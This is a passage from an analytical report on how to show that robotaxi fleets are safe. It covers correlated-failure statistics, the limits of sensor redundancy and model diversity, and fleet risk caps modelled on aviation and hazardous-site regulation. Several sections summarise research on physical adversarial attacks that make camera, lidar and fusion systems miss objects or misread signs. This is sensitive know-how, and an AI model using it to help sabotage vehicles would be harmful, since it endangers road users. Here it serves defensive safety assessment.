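The calculation so far still treats miles as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend it to assessors who doubt this. They use the Klotz model, a simple way to describe a sequence of trials in which each result can affect the next. It has two parameters:

x = the overall probability that a mile includes a failure

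λ = the probability of a failure on a mile that directly follows a failure

If λ equals x, the miles are independent. If λ is smaller, a failure on one mile makes a failure on the next less likely. If λ is larger, failures come in bursts. For instance, if x is one in 100 million and λ is one in a hundred, the mile after a fatal one is a million times more dangerous than usual.

Besides their confidence in the engineering goal, the assessor now states how likely they think it is that failures cluster, and how likely it is that failures make further ones less likely. The remaining probability is their confidence that failures are independent. The method again finds the most pessimistic prior that fits these beliefs.

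For a record without a death, the worst prior puts all of the assessor's belief in clustering on a vehicle whose death rate is just above the limit but whose miles are perfectly correlated. If this vehicle's first mile is safe, all later ones are too, so safe miles after the first are no evidence against it. A good vehicle with a small but positive death rate should eventually have a death, so a very long clean record is better evidence for the correlated vehicle than for the good one.

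In their automated-vehicle example, Salako and Zhao set the limit at one death per 100 million miles, the goal at one per 10 billion and the floor at one per 10¹⁵. The table applies their formula to these values for an assessor who is 90 per cent confident that the vehicle meets the goal. It shows the least confidence the assessor could have that the vehicle meets the limit. The strengths of belief are invented.

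| Miles without a death | No belief in clustering | 1% belief in clustering | 5% belief in clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 96% | 95% | 93% |
| 275 million | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 1 billion | over 99.9% | 99% | 94% |
| 10 billion | over 99.9% | 97% | 87% |
| 50 billion | over 99.9% | 38% | 11% |

For an assessor who sees a 1 per cent chance that failures cluster, assuming independence makes little difference up to a billion miles. An assessor who puts that chance at 5 per cent can never reach 95 per cent confidence, however far the vehicle drives. Salako and Zhao call testing futile in such cases and advise assessors to find stronger evidence before they begin.

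The fall in the bottom rows matters less in practice because no real fleet will drive 50 billion miles without a death, and deaths change the analysis. A few isolated deaths among many safe miles show that the miles are not perfectly correlated, which rules out the odd vehicle. In the illustration, confidence can then approach certainty, although each death greatly increases the distance required. But if the assessor's belief in clustering was at least as strong as their confidence in the goal, the method gives zero confidence after a few isolated deaths, however far the vehicle drives.

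Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence is sometimes harmless and sometimes very optimistic. In one non-vehicle example, software passes 100,000 tests without a failure. Under independence, an assessor can be 99 per cent confident that its failure probability is below about 1 in 21,000. If the assessor has even a 0.35 per cent belief that failures cluster, that limit rises to 1 in 10. Such doubt matters most when the required confidence is close to the highest level the doubt allows.

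The Klotz model is a crude picture of a fleet because it links each mile only to the one before it in a single sequence. A fleet drives thousands of miles in parallel, and a shared flaw can affect them all. The perfectly correlated vehicle is also unrealistic if taken literally, but it can represent more ordinary possibilities that Salako and Zhao mention, such as test conditions that happened to be easy or failures that nobody noticed. A weakness shared by every vehicle that no test has yet triggered would look the same in the test record.

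### One rate for every road

The calculations above also assume that the death rate is the same on every mile. *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) argues that this is clearly implausible, because the risk varies with weather, traffic and road type. A company could build up millions of miles on quiet motorways and learn little about the risk on city streets in the rain.

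Popov instead gives each set of conditions its own accident rate and treats the share of driving in each as uncertain too. In one of his invented examples, five vehicles drive 500 miles in total without an accident. The assessor expected 10 per cent of driving to take place in the most dangerous conditions, but the vehicles spent about a quarter of their miles there, which raises the estimated share to 23 per cent. The estimated accident rate falls in every condition, but the change in the mix outweighs this, so the overall accident forecast rises by about 7 per cent, which an assessor who pooled all the miles would miss.

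The example shows that pooled miles can mislead, but the size of the effect depends on Popov's invented numbers. His assessor started with a weak estimate of the mix of driving conditions, so 500 miles were enough to change it. If the company already knows where its cars will drive, test miles in dangerous places shouldn't change the forecast mix. Popov's model also assumes that performance in one set of conditions gives no information about performance in another, which he admits is a strong assumption. A vehicle that detects pedestrians well in light rain probably does so in sunshine too. A realistic model would probably fall between his and a single pooled rate.

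The criticism applies to Waymo's total. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports that the cities in the comparison have almost no snow, and that the comparison leaves out motorways and cannot fully adjust for time of day. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Waymo could have an excellent record on these roads and still do badly on snowy ones.

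Software updates limit what past miles can prove about the current version. Waymo's 271.3 million miles since 2019 cover many releases, and the August 2025 update introduced the school-bus fault into cars with a long record. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much old evidence carries over to a new version. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, enough to meet the human benchmark in their example. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million more miles. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed.

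### Miles without an attacker

Attacks are an extreme case of changed conditions. If a car has driven past only genuine signs, we learn almost nothing from its record about how it would handle an altered one.

Fleet B, with its 1 per cent yearly chance of a campaign, has a 95 per cent chance of going five years without one. In that time it drives 6 billion miles, nearly 22 times RAND's figure, and causes about 55 deaths from ordinary errors. If no campaign occurs, its recorded rate is 0.92 deaths per 100 million miles, while its true expected rate is 1.00. The gap is small because the assumed chance of a campaign is small. If the true chance were 10 per cent a year, the expected rate would be 1.75, yet the fleet would still have a 59 per cent chance of the same record after five years.

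More miles would not fix this, because what matters is the number of years without an attack campaign. A million cars can drive 50 billion miles in a year, but that is still one year in which somebody might have decided to attack. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly chance of a campaign is below 1 per cent, a company would need about 300 years without one. Seven years without a campaign would only rule out a chance above about 35 per cent a year. Even this assumes that the chance stays constant, which is doubtful for a growing fleet.

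Zhao and colleagues' method gives the same answer more formally. For old miles to count in a new environment, the assessor needs some confidence that the new environment is no more dangerous. If that confidence is no greater than the assessor's doubt about the original goal, the method gives zero confidence in the new environment, however many miles the vehicle drove in the old one. Nobody could seriously believe that a road is no more dangerous with an attacker than without one.

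### What staged attack tests could add

A company could test its own cars before any attack by driving them past altered signs on a closed track, in different light and at different speeds, and recording how often they misperceive the signs. This would estimate the chance of misperception, which is one factor in the loss given a campaign. The company could also add dummy vehicles and pedestrians to estimate how often a misperception leads to a crash. It could add false signs to recorded drives to measure how long its staff take to notice a pattern.

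The cars share software, so these tests need only a few of them to represent the whole fleet. No comparable test exists for human drivers, because a result for one person doesn't carry over to the next.

Testers still have to count independent trials correctly. In Wang and colleagues' test of production cars, each altered sign gave the same result on all three runs. Repeated passes by the same design therefore added little, so the design is a better unit to count than the pass. If a company tries 30 designs and none works, the share of such designs that would work is at most about 10 per cent by the zero-failure bound. With 300 designs, the limit falls to about 1 per cent.

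That limit is weak protection against a patient attacker. If 1 per cent of designs work, an attacker who tries 300 has a 95 per cent chance of finding one that works. This calculation assumes that the attacker draws from the same pool of designs as the testers, but a new method may succeed where every known one fails. Salako and Zhao's statistics require tests to occur with the same probabilities as the situations a system will meet in use. Attacks have no such probabilities, because an attacker looks for the cases that the testers missed.

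Popov raises a related objection to scenario testing, in which companies build a safety argument from a limited set of staged or simulated situations. He says the results do not translate into expected losses without an estimate of how often each situation occurs. Staged attacks have the same limitation, since they cannot show how likely anyone is to start an attack campaign. A company would also have to repeat them after each release.

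Staged tests are much better at finding a weakness than at ruling one out. One design that works on every pass proves the fleet has a problem, and the company can fix it before anyone exploits it. If every design fails, the company has good evidence about the attacks it tried and can set a more realistic estimate of the chance of misperception in a campaign that uses those attacks.

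## Whether redundant sensors or varied models restore independence

To keep its vehicles from all failing in the same way, a company can fit each vehicle with sensors that work on different physical principles, or install different models in different vehicles. Extra sensors make each vehicle harder to fool, while varied models limit how many vehicles one attack can fool.

### Multiplying small failure rates

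If a camera and a radar err independently, they will very rarely both miss the same lorry. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua base a safety argument on multiplying such small failure rates. They worked at Mobileye, which supplied the camera system that McAfee later fooled with tape.

Their target is 10⁻⁹ fatalities per hour of driving, a thousand times lower than their estimate for human drivers and a hundred times lower than the EU's indicative value. Proving such a rate directly would take on the order of a billion hours of driving, or a year of recordings from 3.3 million cars.

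They propose three subsystems instead, each engineered separately and based on a different technology. Every subsystem judges whether the current situation is dangerous, and the majority decides. A subsystem can err through a miss, when it treats a dangerous situation as safe, or through a ghost, when it reports a danger that isn't there. The argument requires these errors to be nearly independent, which the paper defines as follows for any two subsystems:

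P(both err) ≤ c × P(first errs) × P(second errs)

If c is 1, joint errors are no more common than chance would make them, and if c is 10, they may be up to ten times as common. The condition sets only an upper limit because having fewer joint errors than chance would produce doesn't reduce safety.

The majority misses a danger only when at least two of the three subsystems miss it. If each subsystem misses with probability at most p, and any two miss together with probability at most cp², the vote misses with probability at most 3cp². Ghosts add at most the same amount, for a total of 6cp². If c is 1, as it is when the subsystems fail independently, a p of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour is enough to reach 10⁻⁹. The company can then test each subsystem on about 10⁵ hours of data instead of 10⁹. A hundred vehicles driving day and night would record 10⁵ hours in six weeks.

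The vote needs a third channel because two channels that disagree give no majority. If a vehicle with two sensors brakes when either reports an obstacle, it will brake for false detections from either one, but if it brakes only when they agree, it will miss any obstacle that either sensor misses.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use examples to argue that sensor errors are nearly independent. Radar works well in bad weather but can err because of irrelevant metal objects, while a camera handles those objects well but struggles in bad weather. Fog affects both camera and lidar, but the camera tends to miss objects while the lidar tends to report false ones caused by particles in the air, so the errors are of different types. The examples are plausible, but they don't give a value for c.

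Measuring c is much harder than measuring p. In 10⁵ hours, a subsystem with an error rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour makes about one error, which is too few to estimate how often two subsystems err together. By the zero-failure bound, showing that fewer than 1 per cent of one subsystem's errors coincide with another's would take about 300 errors without a coincidence, or 30 million hours. Engineers could collect errors faster by deliberately driving in fog or heavy rain, but the result would apply mainly to those conditions.

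### When a few failures share a cause

Reliability engineers often describe partly shared failures with a beta factor, β, the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a cause it shares with the other channel. If each of two channels fails with probability p:

chance that both fail ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers independent failures that happen to coincide. The table applies the formula to two channels that each fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour.

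| Failures with a shared cause | Chance per hour that both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻¹⁰ | Same |
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ | 100 times higher |
| 1% | 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 times higher |
| 10% | 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 times higher |
| All | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 times higher |

The last column is Mobileye's c. If one failure in a hundred has a shared cause, c is about 1,000, and the three-way vote could err at a rate of up to 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 600 times the target. Meeting the target of 10⁻⁹ would then require each subsystem to have an error rate of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which would take on the order of 60 million hours to test. Redundancy is still worth having, because that is far fewer than a billion hours, but it cuts testing time about seventeenfold instead of ten-thousandfold.

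Shared causes also reduce the benefit of better components. Halving each component's failure probability p cuts joint failures of two components to a quarter if they fail independently, but only to half if shared causes dominate.

Engineers estimate β from ordinary failures, such as a power fault that disables two sensors. An attack designed to defeat both channels wouldn't appear in those records. Nearly every failure such an attack causes is shared, so β for those failures is close to 1.

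### Why separately written programs fail together

Separately written programs can fail on the same inputs, though software engineers once hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Across a million test cases, versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

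*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) compares this experiment with a 2008 study of a programming competition with many thousands of entrants. On average, a pair of different programs failed ten to a hundred times less often than a single program. That is a beta factor, or share of failures in common, of 1 to 10 per cent, so the 1 per cent in the example above is at the favourable end. Two channels that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ would together reach 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷, well short of the 10⁻¹⁰ expected if they failed independently. The programs in these studies were much simpler than a perception network, so the range is only a rough guide.

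A model published in 1985 by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explains why independent teams don't produce independent failures. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the fraction of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. Averaged over inputs:

chance that one program fails = average of θ

chance that two programs both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

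The variance is never negative, so two programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and more often whenever difficulty varies. Suppose 1 per cent of street scenes are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and on none of the rest. Each program then fails on one scene in 1,000. Because the same scenes are hard for both, two programs fail together on one scene in 10,000, even if neither team copied the other. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on one scene in a million, a hundredth as often.

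Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to programs built by different methods, which may be prone to fail on different inputs. The variance becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If every scene that is hard for the camera is easy for the radar, both fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This is the best theoretical support for Mobileye's argument, since a camera and a radar differ far more than two programs written to the same specification. An attacker would look for a scene that is hard for both.

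Neural networks trained on similar data also tend to struggle with the same inputs. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, had up to 20 networks vote on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Each network was right about 80 per cent of the time, and adding more to the vote barely improved the result because their answers were highly correlated.

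Retraining can also remove variety that a company relies on. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that classifies internet traffic as clean or hostile. Its accuracy rose from 97.7 to 99 per cent, but it misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test sessions that it had previously got right. In a vehicle, a camera network might compensate for a weakness in the lidar, and an update that improves the camera network's average accuracy could remove that protection. Bloomfield and colleagues did not observe this in a vehicle, but their results do not rule it out.

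### Attacks on several sensors

Many researchers treated sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, as a general defence against perception attacks because an attacker seemed unlikely to fool every sensor at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* and found that a single physical object could go undetected by both cameras and LiDAR. Their objects defeated the fusion software of two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, in more than 90 per cent of trials on recorded street scenes. In simulation, a vehicle running Apollo hit an altered traffic cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

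In the smaller physical tests, a lidar on a vehicle failed to detect the printed object in 107 of 108 frames. The researchers tested camera and lidar together only in a miniature set-up, where the object evaded both 85 to 90 per cent of the time. They also assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the fusion software. However, objects built to fool one fusion algorithm also fooled others about 75 per cent of the time on average, so an attacker might not need to know the exact software.

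Later studies found that attacking one sensor can be enough to fool a model that combines several. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a lidar-spoofing attack from 2022 that compromised all eight perception algorithms tested, including some that combined lidar with a camera. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, made a car undetectable to a fusion model by changing only the lidar data. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) defeated fusion models through the camera alone, although the lidar usually contributes more to detecting objects in three dimensions.

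These results conflict with the arithmetic of voting because the models merge the sensors' data inside one network, where a corrupted input can outweigh a sound one. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, show how unequal the sensors can be. They disturbed one sensor at a time in five fusion models, using recorded data. Strong motion blur on the front camera cut the detection score of both object-detection models by about a quarter, while deleting 70 per cent of the radar points cut it by only about 3 per cent.

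The radar disturbances had a small effect partly because the models use the radar so little, so the result is not clear evidence of robustness. According to Zhou and colleagues, such detectors commonly use the camera to propose objects and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. In a design like that, the radar can refine the position of a lorry that the camera has found, but it can't add one that the camera missed, so the vehicle depends on the camera alone to find objects.

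The quarter may understate the damage. Several kinds of blur lowered the scores to nearly the same minimum, possibly because the researchers altered only the front camera's images while the score also covered other directions. If so, strong blur removed most of what the models could detect ahead.

There is still little evidence on production vehicles. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of perception attacks and found that only a few examined fusion and that real-world testing was limited. One of those few reported objects that interfered with camera, lidar and radar at once and got past redundancy checks. Khan and colleagues also produced false obstacles by combining infrared light with lidar spoofing, but only in simulation. Production systems may keep their channels more separate than the academic models do, but outsiders can rarely check whether they do.

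A vehicle may also have a separate emergency brake that uses radar or ultrasound. Cao and colleagues doubt that it would prevent every crash, and cite a study in which the emergency brakes in popular cars failed to avoid 60 per cent of crashes. Even a successful emergency stop can lead to a rear-end collision.

Extra sensors add little protection against altered road signs, since lidar and radar cannot read a printed speed limit. Lidar can detect a sign's shape, but a stored map is the main independent check on the sign's meaning.

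Redundant sensors still make an attack harder, because they make failures within a vehicle more independent of one another. A printed patch on the back of a lorry changes its colours but not its shape, so a lidar channel that can trigger braking by itself should still detect the lorry. If such a channel cut the yearly chance of a successful campaign against Fleet B from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, expected campaign deaths would fall from 1 a year to 0.1. But redundancy doesn't make identical cars fail independently of one another, so a campaign that defeated both channels would work on every car in the fleet and still kill 100 people.

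### Different models in different vehicles

An attacker can buy one product, extract the network the manufacturer installed, study it and then attack every copy. Song and colleagues propose countering this with a moving target defence, an idea from computer security in which a system keeps changing so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Each device makes random changes to the factory network and retrains it to produce its own private versions. The versions vote on each image, and disagreement among them signals a possible attack.

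In the researchers' tests, altered images that always fooled the original network fooled a new network of the same design 7 per cent of the time for German traffic signs and handwritten digits, and 17 per cent for the photographs. With 20 retrained versions voting, the defence gave the right answer for 98 per cent of the altered traffic signs and photographs. It did less well on digits, but using networks trained from scratch raised its accuracy on them to nearly 100 per cent. Disagreement among the versions flagged about half of the attacks with three versions and more than 90 per cent with 20.

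Networks of this size needed only modest computing. A small embedded computer retrained 20 traffic-sign networks in about 45 minutes, which an electric car could do while charging. Running the versions one at a time and stopping once enough of them agreed took between a fifth and a half of the computing time of running all 20 together.

These gains probably overstate the protection a vehicle would get. The networks classified cropped images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the alterations were almost invisible. For the photographs, attacks carried over better as the alterations became more obvious, and someone placing a false sign by the road doesn't need to make the alterations invisible. Private retraining should work well against patterns that exploit the quirks of one set of weights, but much less well against attacks, such as Ma and colleagues' false signs, that target features every version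 learns. Song and colleagues tested attacks built on the factory network, but an attacker could also retrain many versions and search for a pattern that fools most of them.

In its most accurate mode, the defence relies on a person to classify any image that causes disagreement. With settings that stopped nearly every attack on traffic signs, it also raised a false alarm for 4 per cent of genuine signs. A robotaxi has no driver, so these requests would go to remote assistants. If 3,000 cars each passed 200 signs a day, they would send 24,000 unnecessary requests, or more than 340 for each of Waymo's 70 operators.

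Vehicles that retrain themselves would also be hard to approve, because each car would be a separate configuration. The 2026 UN regulation's bar on self-modifying, real-time learning might not cover overnight retraining, but the reasons for the bar seem to apply. Song and colleagues mention that the manufacturer could instead create several versions before sale. They consider this a weaker defence because the versions stay fixed, but the company could test each one before release.

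### Splitting a fleet into several stacks

Suppose that a campaign against a fleet with one perception stack has probability q in any year and kills D people. The company then divides the fleet into k equal groups with different stacks, and mixes the groups on the same streets. Only one in k of the cars that pass an altered sign now has the vulnerable stack, so a campaign against one group kills D/k people. If no attack transfers between groups, and each group has its own independent chance q of a campaign:

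expected deaths = k × q × (D/k) = qD

variance = k × q(1 − q) × (D/k)² = q(1 − q)D² ÷ k

The expected toll stays the same, but the variance falls by a factor of k. The table applies this to Fleet B, where q is 1 per cent and D is 100. The last column also includes the 11 ordinary deaths a year.

| Stacks | Deaths per campaign | Chance of at least one campaign a year | Expected campaign deaths a year | Standard deviation of all deaths |
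|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 50 | 2.0% | 1 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 25 | 3.9% | 1 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.6% | 1 | 4.6 |

With ten stacks, the yearly toll is nearly as predictable as that of Fleet A, whose standard deviation is 3.5. Campaigns become more frequent and much smaller. For 100 people to die in campaigns in one year, all ten groups would have to suffer one, and the formula gives a probability of one in 10²⁰ for that. This figure is not credible because it depends entirely on the groups being independent, and one capable attacker could prepare ten attacks. The same assumption failed for redundant programs.

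Transfer brings the shared risk back. If the campaign losses of any two groups have correlation r, the variance is multiplied by the same kind of bracket as for correlated cars:

variance = [q(1 − q)D² ÷ k] × [1 + (k − 1)r]

With r at 0.1, ten stacks leave 19 per cent of the original variance. With r at 0.5, they leave 55 per cent, and no number of stacks could bring it below half. Between car makers, r is probably low for attacks that hide signs and high for false signs, because the two kinds of attack transfer so differently. It is probably higher between versions from one company, which share recordings, sensors and engineers. Song and colleagues also found that attacks transferred more readily to retrained copies than to networks trained from scratch, so variety created by retraining may offer less protection. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest other sources of variety, including different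 training data, network designs and development tools. None of these would stop lidar spoofing if every car carried the same lidar.

Expected deaths stay at qD only if each stack attracts as many attackers as the whole fleet did before. If the number of attackers is fixed and each can prepare an attack on only one stack, expected deaths also fall by a factor of k. That could well be the more realistic case for amateurs who copy a published attack.

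Giving each city its own stack would be convenient for testing, but every car passing an altered sign in a city would then have the same weakness. A campaign within that city would kill as many people as it would if the whole fleet ran one stack.

Mixing the stacks can also reveal an attack sooner, an advantage the variance formula leaves out. When three stacks detect a stop sign and the fourth repeatedly doesn't, the company has evidence of a problem at that junction before anyone crashes. Copies of one network would all make the same error, so they wouldn't disagree. Earlier detection would reduce the number of days in the loss formula. If a campaign against one of four stacks lasted two days instead of ten, it would kill 5 people instead of 25. The company could also withdraw the affected quarter of its cars instead of halting the whole fleet.

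### What variety costs

Every stack needs its own evidence of safety. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need about 16 months to drive the 275 million death-free miles that the zero-failure bound requires. If it split those miles evenly among four unrelated stacks, each would need five and a half years. Closely related stacks could share some evidence, as successive versions of one stack can. But stacks similar enough to share evidence are also more likely to share weaknesses, so shortening the testing this way would give up some of the protection that varied stacks provide.

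Maintenance costs would also grow, because each correction would require engineers to retrain, test and release several models, and each retraining could introduce new errors. If the extra work delays corrections, dangerous faults will stay on the road longer. Ordinary errors cause 11 of Fleet B's 12 expected deaths, and splitting the fleet into ten stacks would raise the expected toll if it increased ordinary deaths by even 1 per cent.

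An attacker may also choose the weakest stack. Suppose each stack has a one-in-four chance of containing a weakness that a determined attacker can find, in line with Wang and colleagues' test, where one of four car models was vulnerable. The chance that the attacker finds nothing is 75 per cent for a company with one stack, but only 32 per cent for a company with four independent stacks. If the attacker exploits every weakness, the expected toll is 25 deaths in both cases, because each weak stack among the four exposes only a quarter of the cars. But if less testing per stack raises the chance of a weakness to 35 per cent, the expected toll with four stacks rises to 35 deaths.

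Varied perception also doesn't prevent failures in other parts that the fleet shares. Waymo's towed-pickup and school-bus errors arose in prediction, and its trouble in the blackout arose in remote assistance. Four different perception stacks that shared the same prediction software and remote assistance would probably have done no better in any of these cases.

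## Limits on the total risk of a fleet

A fleet risk limit caps the harm from all vehicles that share a design. The limit can apply to the expected total harm, the chance of any harmful event, or the frequency of large events. The choice matters a great deal when vehicles can fail together.

A fleet of 100,000 cars might have two flaws. The scattered flaw kills one person a year on average, in unrelated crashes. The campaign flaw, which is the shared part of Fleet B's risk, creates a 1 per cent chance each year of an attack campaign that kills 100 people.

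| Possible cap | Scattered flaw | Campaign flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one death in a year | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of 50 or more deaths in a year | practically zero | 1% |

A cap on expected deaths is equally hard for both flaws to meet. A cap on the chance of any death is easier for the campaign flaw to meet, because its deaths all come in the same few years. Only a cap on large events is easier for the scattered flaw to meet.

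### Expected deaths over a fleet's life

Aviation regulators already estimate the expected harm from a defect across a whole fleet. When a defect appears in airliners already in service, engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimate how many people it would kill over the fleet's remaining life if nobody corrected it. Their method dates from 2011. The agency put a revised version out for comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). The draft, the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, uses this calculation:

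expected deaths = defects per flight hour × hours the fleet will fly × chance that a defect causes an accident × deaths per accident

For aircraft carrying 150 or more people, the fleet guideline is 3 expected deaths. For smaller aircraft, it is 0.02 "weighted events", which are expected accidents multiplied by the share of people on board who would die. The two guidelines meet at 150 people, since 3 ÷ 150 = 0.02. A separate guideline for individual risk is 10⁻⁷ deaths per flight hour. A defect can count as a safety issue if it exceeds either the fleet or the individual guideline.

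One of the handbook's worked examples shows why the FAA uses both guidelines. A fictional airliner has had nine short circuits in its entertainment controls over 8.64 million flight hours. The fleet, averaging 335 aircraft, will fly about 8.5 million more hours over 33 years, so engineers expect 8.8 more short circuits. Each has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a crash, which would kill 68 per cent of those on board. The result is 0.03 weighted events, 50 per cent above the fleet guideline. The risk to an individual is 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, nearly 30 times below its guideline, so a per-hour target alone would leave the defect in service.

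The FAA defines a fleet as all the aircraft that could have a given defect and are similar enough to analyse together. For road vehicles, an equivalent definition would cover every car with the same perception software and, if the flaw is in a supplier's camera, cars of other brands that use that camera.

The risk from a shared flaw can far exceed a fleet guideline, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. In 2018, after the first of two fatal crashes, the FAA projected that a flaw in the aircraft's flight controls would cause 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the fleet's life if nobody fixed it. The projected number of crashes was 770 times the guideline of 0.02, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and issued new instructions to pilots as an interim measure, which did not prevent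 a second crash that killed 157 people in March 2019.

The FAA's guidelines also set a ceiling for the period between discovery and repair, which is again 3 expected deaths, or 1 if the repair is meant to prevent a second catastrophic accident. A robotaxi regulator could use the same idea to decide how long a fleet may keep driving. Fleet B would reach 3 deaths in about seven hours in the campaign that kills ten people a day, and in 15 days in the milder campaign that kills one person every five days. Waymo's software repairs took between 32 and 79 days, so a limit like this would require it to restrict its cars before the repair was ready, as it did within a day in the flood case.

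The FAA describes its fleet risk value as a statistical expectation, so the value does not depend on whether deaths are clustered. Suppose a regulator applied the guideline of 3 deaths to Fleet B's weakness to altered signs over a ten-year fleet life, and a campaign would kill 100 people. If the yearly chance of a campaign were 1 per cent, the weakness would fail, with 10 expected deaths. If the chance were 0.1 per cent, it would pass, with 1 expected death, although a campaign would kill as many people as before.

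Uncertainty makes the guideline harder to apply. The National Academies' *Overview of TARAM* (2022) found that FAA engineers compare a single best estimate with the guideline and give no range. If the yearly chance of a campaign could be from 0.1 to 10 per cent, Fleet B's expected deaths over ten years could range from 1 to 100. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) recommends checking whether the range overlaps the guideline, because an overlap means the analysis is not good enough for a clear decision. Fleet B's range overlaps it, so a regulator following this advice would ask for better evidence before accepting the weakness.

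### The chance that anything happens at all

The US Department of Defense's standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), describes the probability of a hazard both for a single item and for the whole fleet. It sorts hazards by severity and probability, and a more serious combination needs approval from a more senior official. The table paraphrases the probability levels, which also appear in a presentation published by NDIA, a defence industry association.

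| Level | One item over its life | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Likely to happen often | Happens continuously |
| Probable | Will happen several times | Will happen frequently |
| Occasional | Likely to happen at some point | Will happen several times |
| Remote | Unlikely but possible | Unlikely, but can reasonably be expected |
| Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it won't happen | Unlikely but possible |

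The standard's appendix suggests a probability for each level. A hazard rated remote has between a one-in-a-thousand and a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in an item's lifetime. In a fleet of 10,000, that ranges from ten expected events to a 1 per cent chance of one. The item's rating alone therefore doesn't determine how many events to expect across the fleet, so analysts have to consider the fleet's size separately.

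They also have to consider whether the items fail independently. If p is the chance for one item and n is the number of items, then for independent failures:

chance of at least one event ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

If each vehicle independently has a one in a thousand chance of failing, a fleet of 10,000 is almost certain to have at least one failure. If a single shared cause made every vehicle fail together, the chance of any failure would be only one in a thousand, but all 10,000 vehicles would fail at once. An analyst who considered only the chance of at least one failure would rate the second fleet as safer.

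The Department of Defense amended the standard in September 2023. A later NDIA presentation describes a working group that will recommend whether to revise it, cancel it or replace parts of it.

### How often large accidents happen

Regulators of chemical plants and other hazardous sites use F-N curves to address large accidents directly. An F-N curve plots F, the number of events a year that kill N or more people, against N on logarithmic axes. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and a site is unacceptable if its curve rises above the line.

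In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. Under a line through that point with a slope of −1, accidents with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer. Dutch guidance for hazardous sites uses a slope of −2, so they must be a hundred times rarer.

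| Deaths in one event | British point with a slope of −1 | Dutch line, slope of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| 100 or more | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 10 million years |
| 1,000 or more | Once in 100,000 years | Once in a billion years |

With a slope of −1, an accident that kills 100 people may contribute as many expected deaths as one that kills ten, but with a slope of −2 it may contribute only a tenth as many. The steeper slope penalizes large accidents, and a regulator who adopts it accepts some extra expected deaths in small accidents to prevent a disaster.

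The yearly chance of a campaign against Fleet B is 100 times the frequency the British line allows for 100 deaths, and 100,000 times the frequency the Dutch line allows. Both lines are too strict for a fleet that serves many cities, because they are meant for a single site. A line for road vehicles would need its own level, and that level would have to be justified, but the slope could stay the same.

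The F-N curve also depends on what counts as an event. A chemical explosion kills its victims at about the same time, whereas an attack on road signs would kill one or two people at a time, at many junctions, over several days. If analysts count each crash separately, Fleet B never has a large accident, and the attack does not show up on the F-N curve. To capture it, they would have to count all deaths from one cause as one event.

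Grouping deaths by cause can also be too broad. If one weak spot in the software caused all 11 of Fleet B's ordinary deaths in a year, in unrelated places, few people would call that a disaster. A workable rule might group deaths that come from the same trigger, such as one set of altered signs, within a fixed period. Investigators would then have to connect the crashes, as Waymo did with the two cars that hit the same pickup.

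### Effectively no incidents

Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, has made the most direct proposal for a fleet limit on road vehicles. Its *What is an acceptable risk?*, a preview of a talk at the 2025 Safetronic conference, calls the goal "effectively no fleet incidents" (ENFLI), meaning that a critical event should be so improbable that nobody expects one in the product's lifetime.

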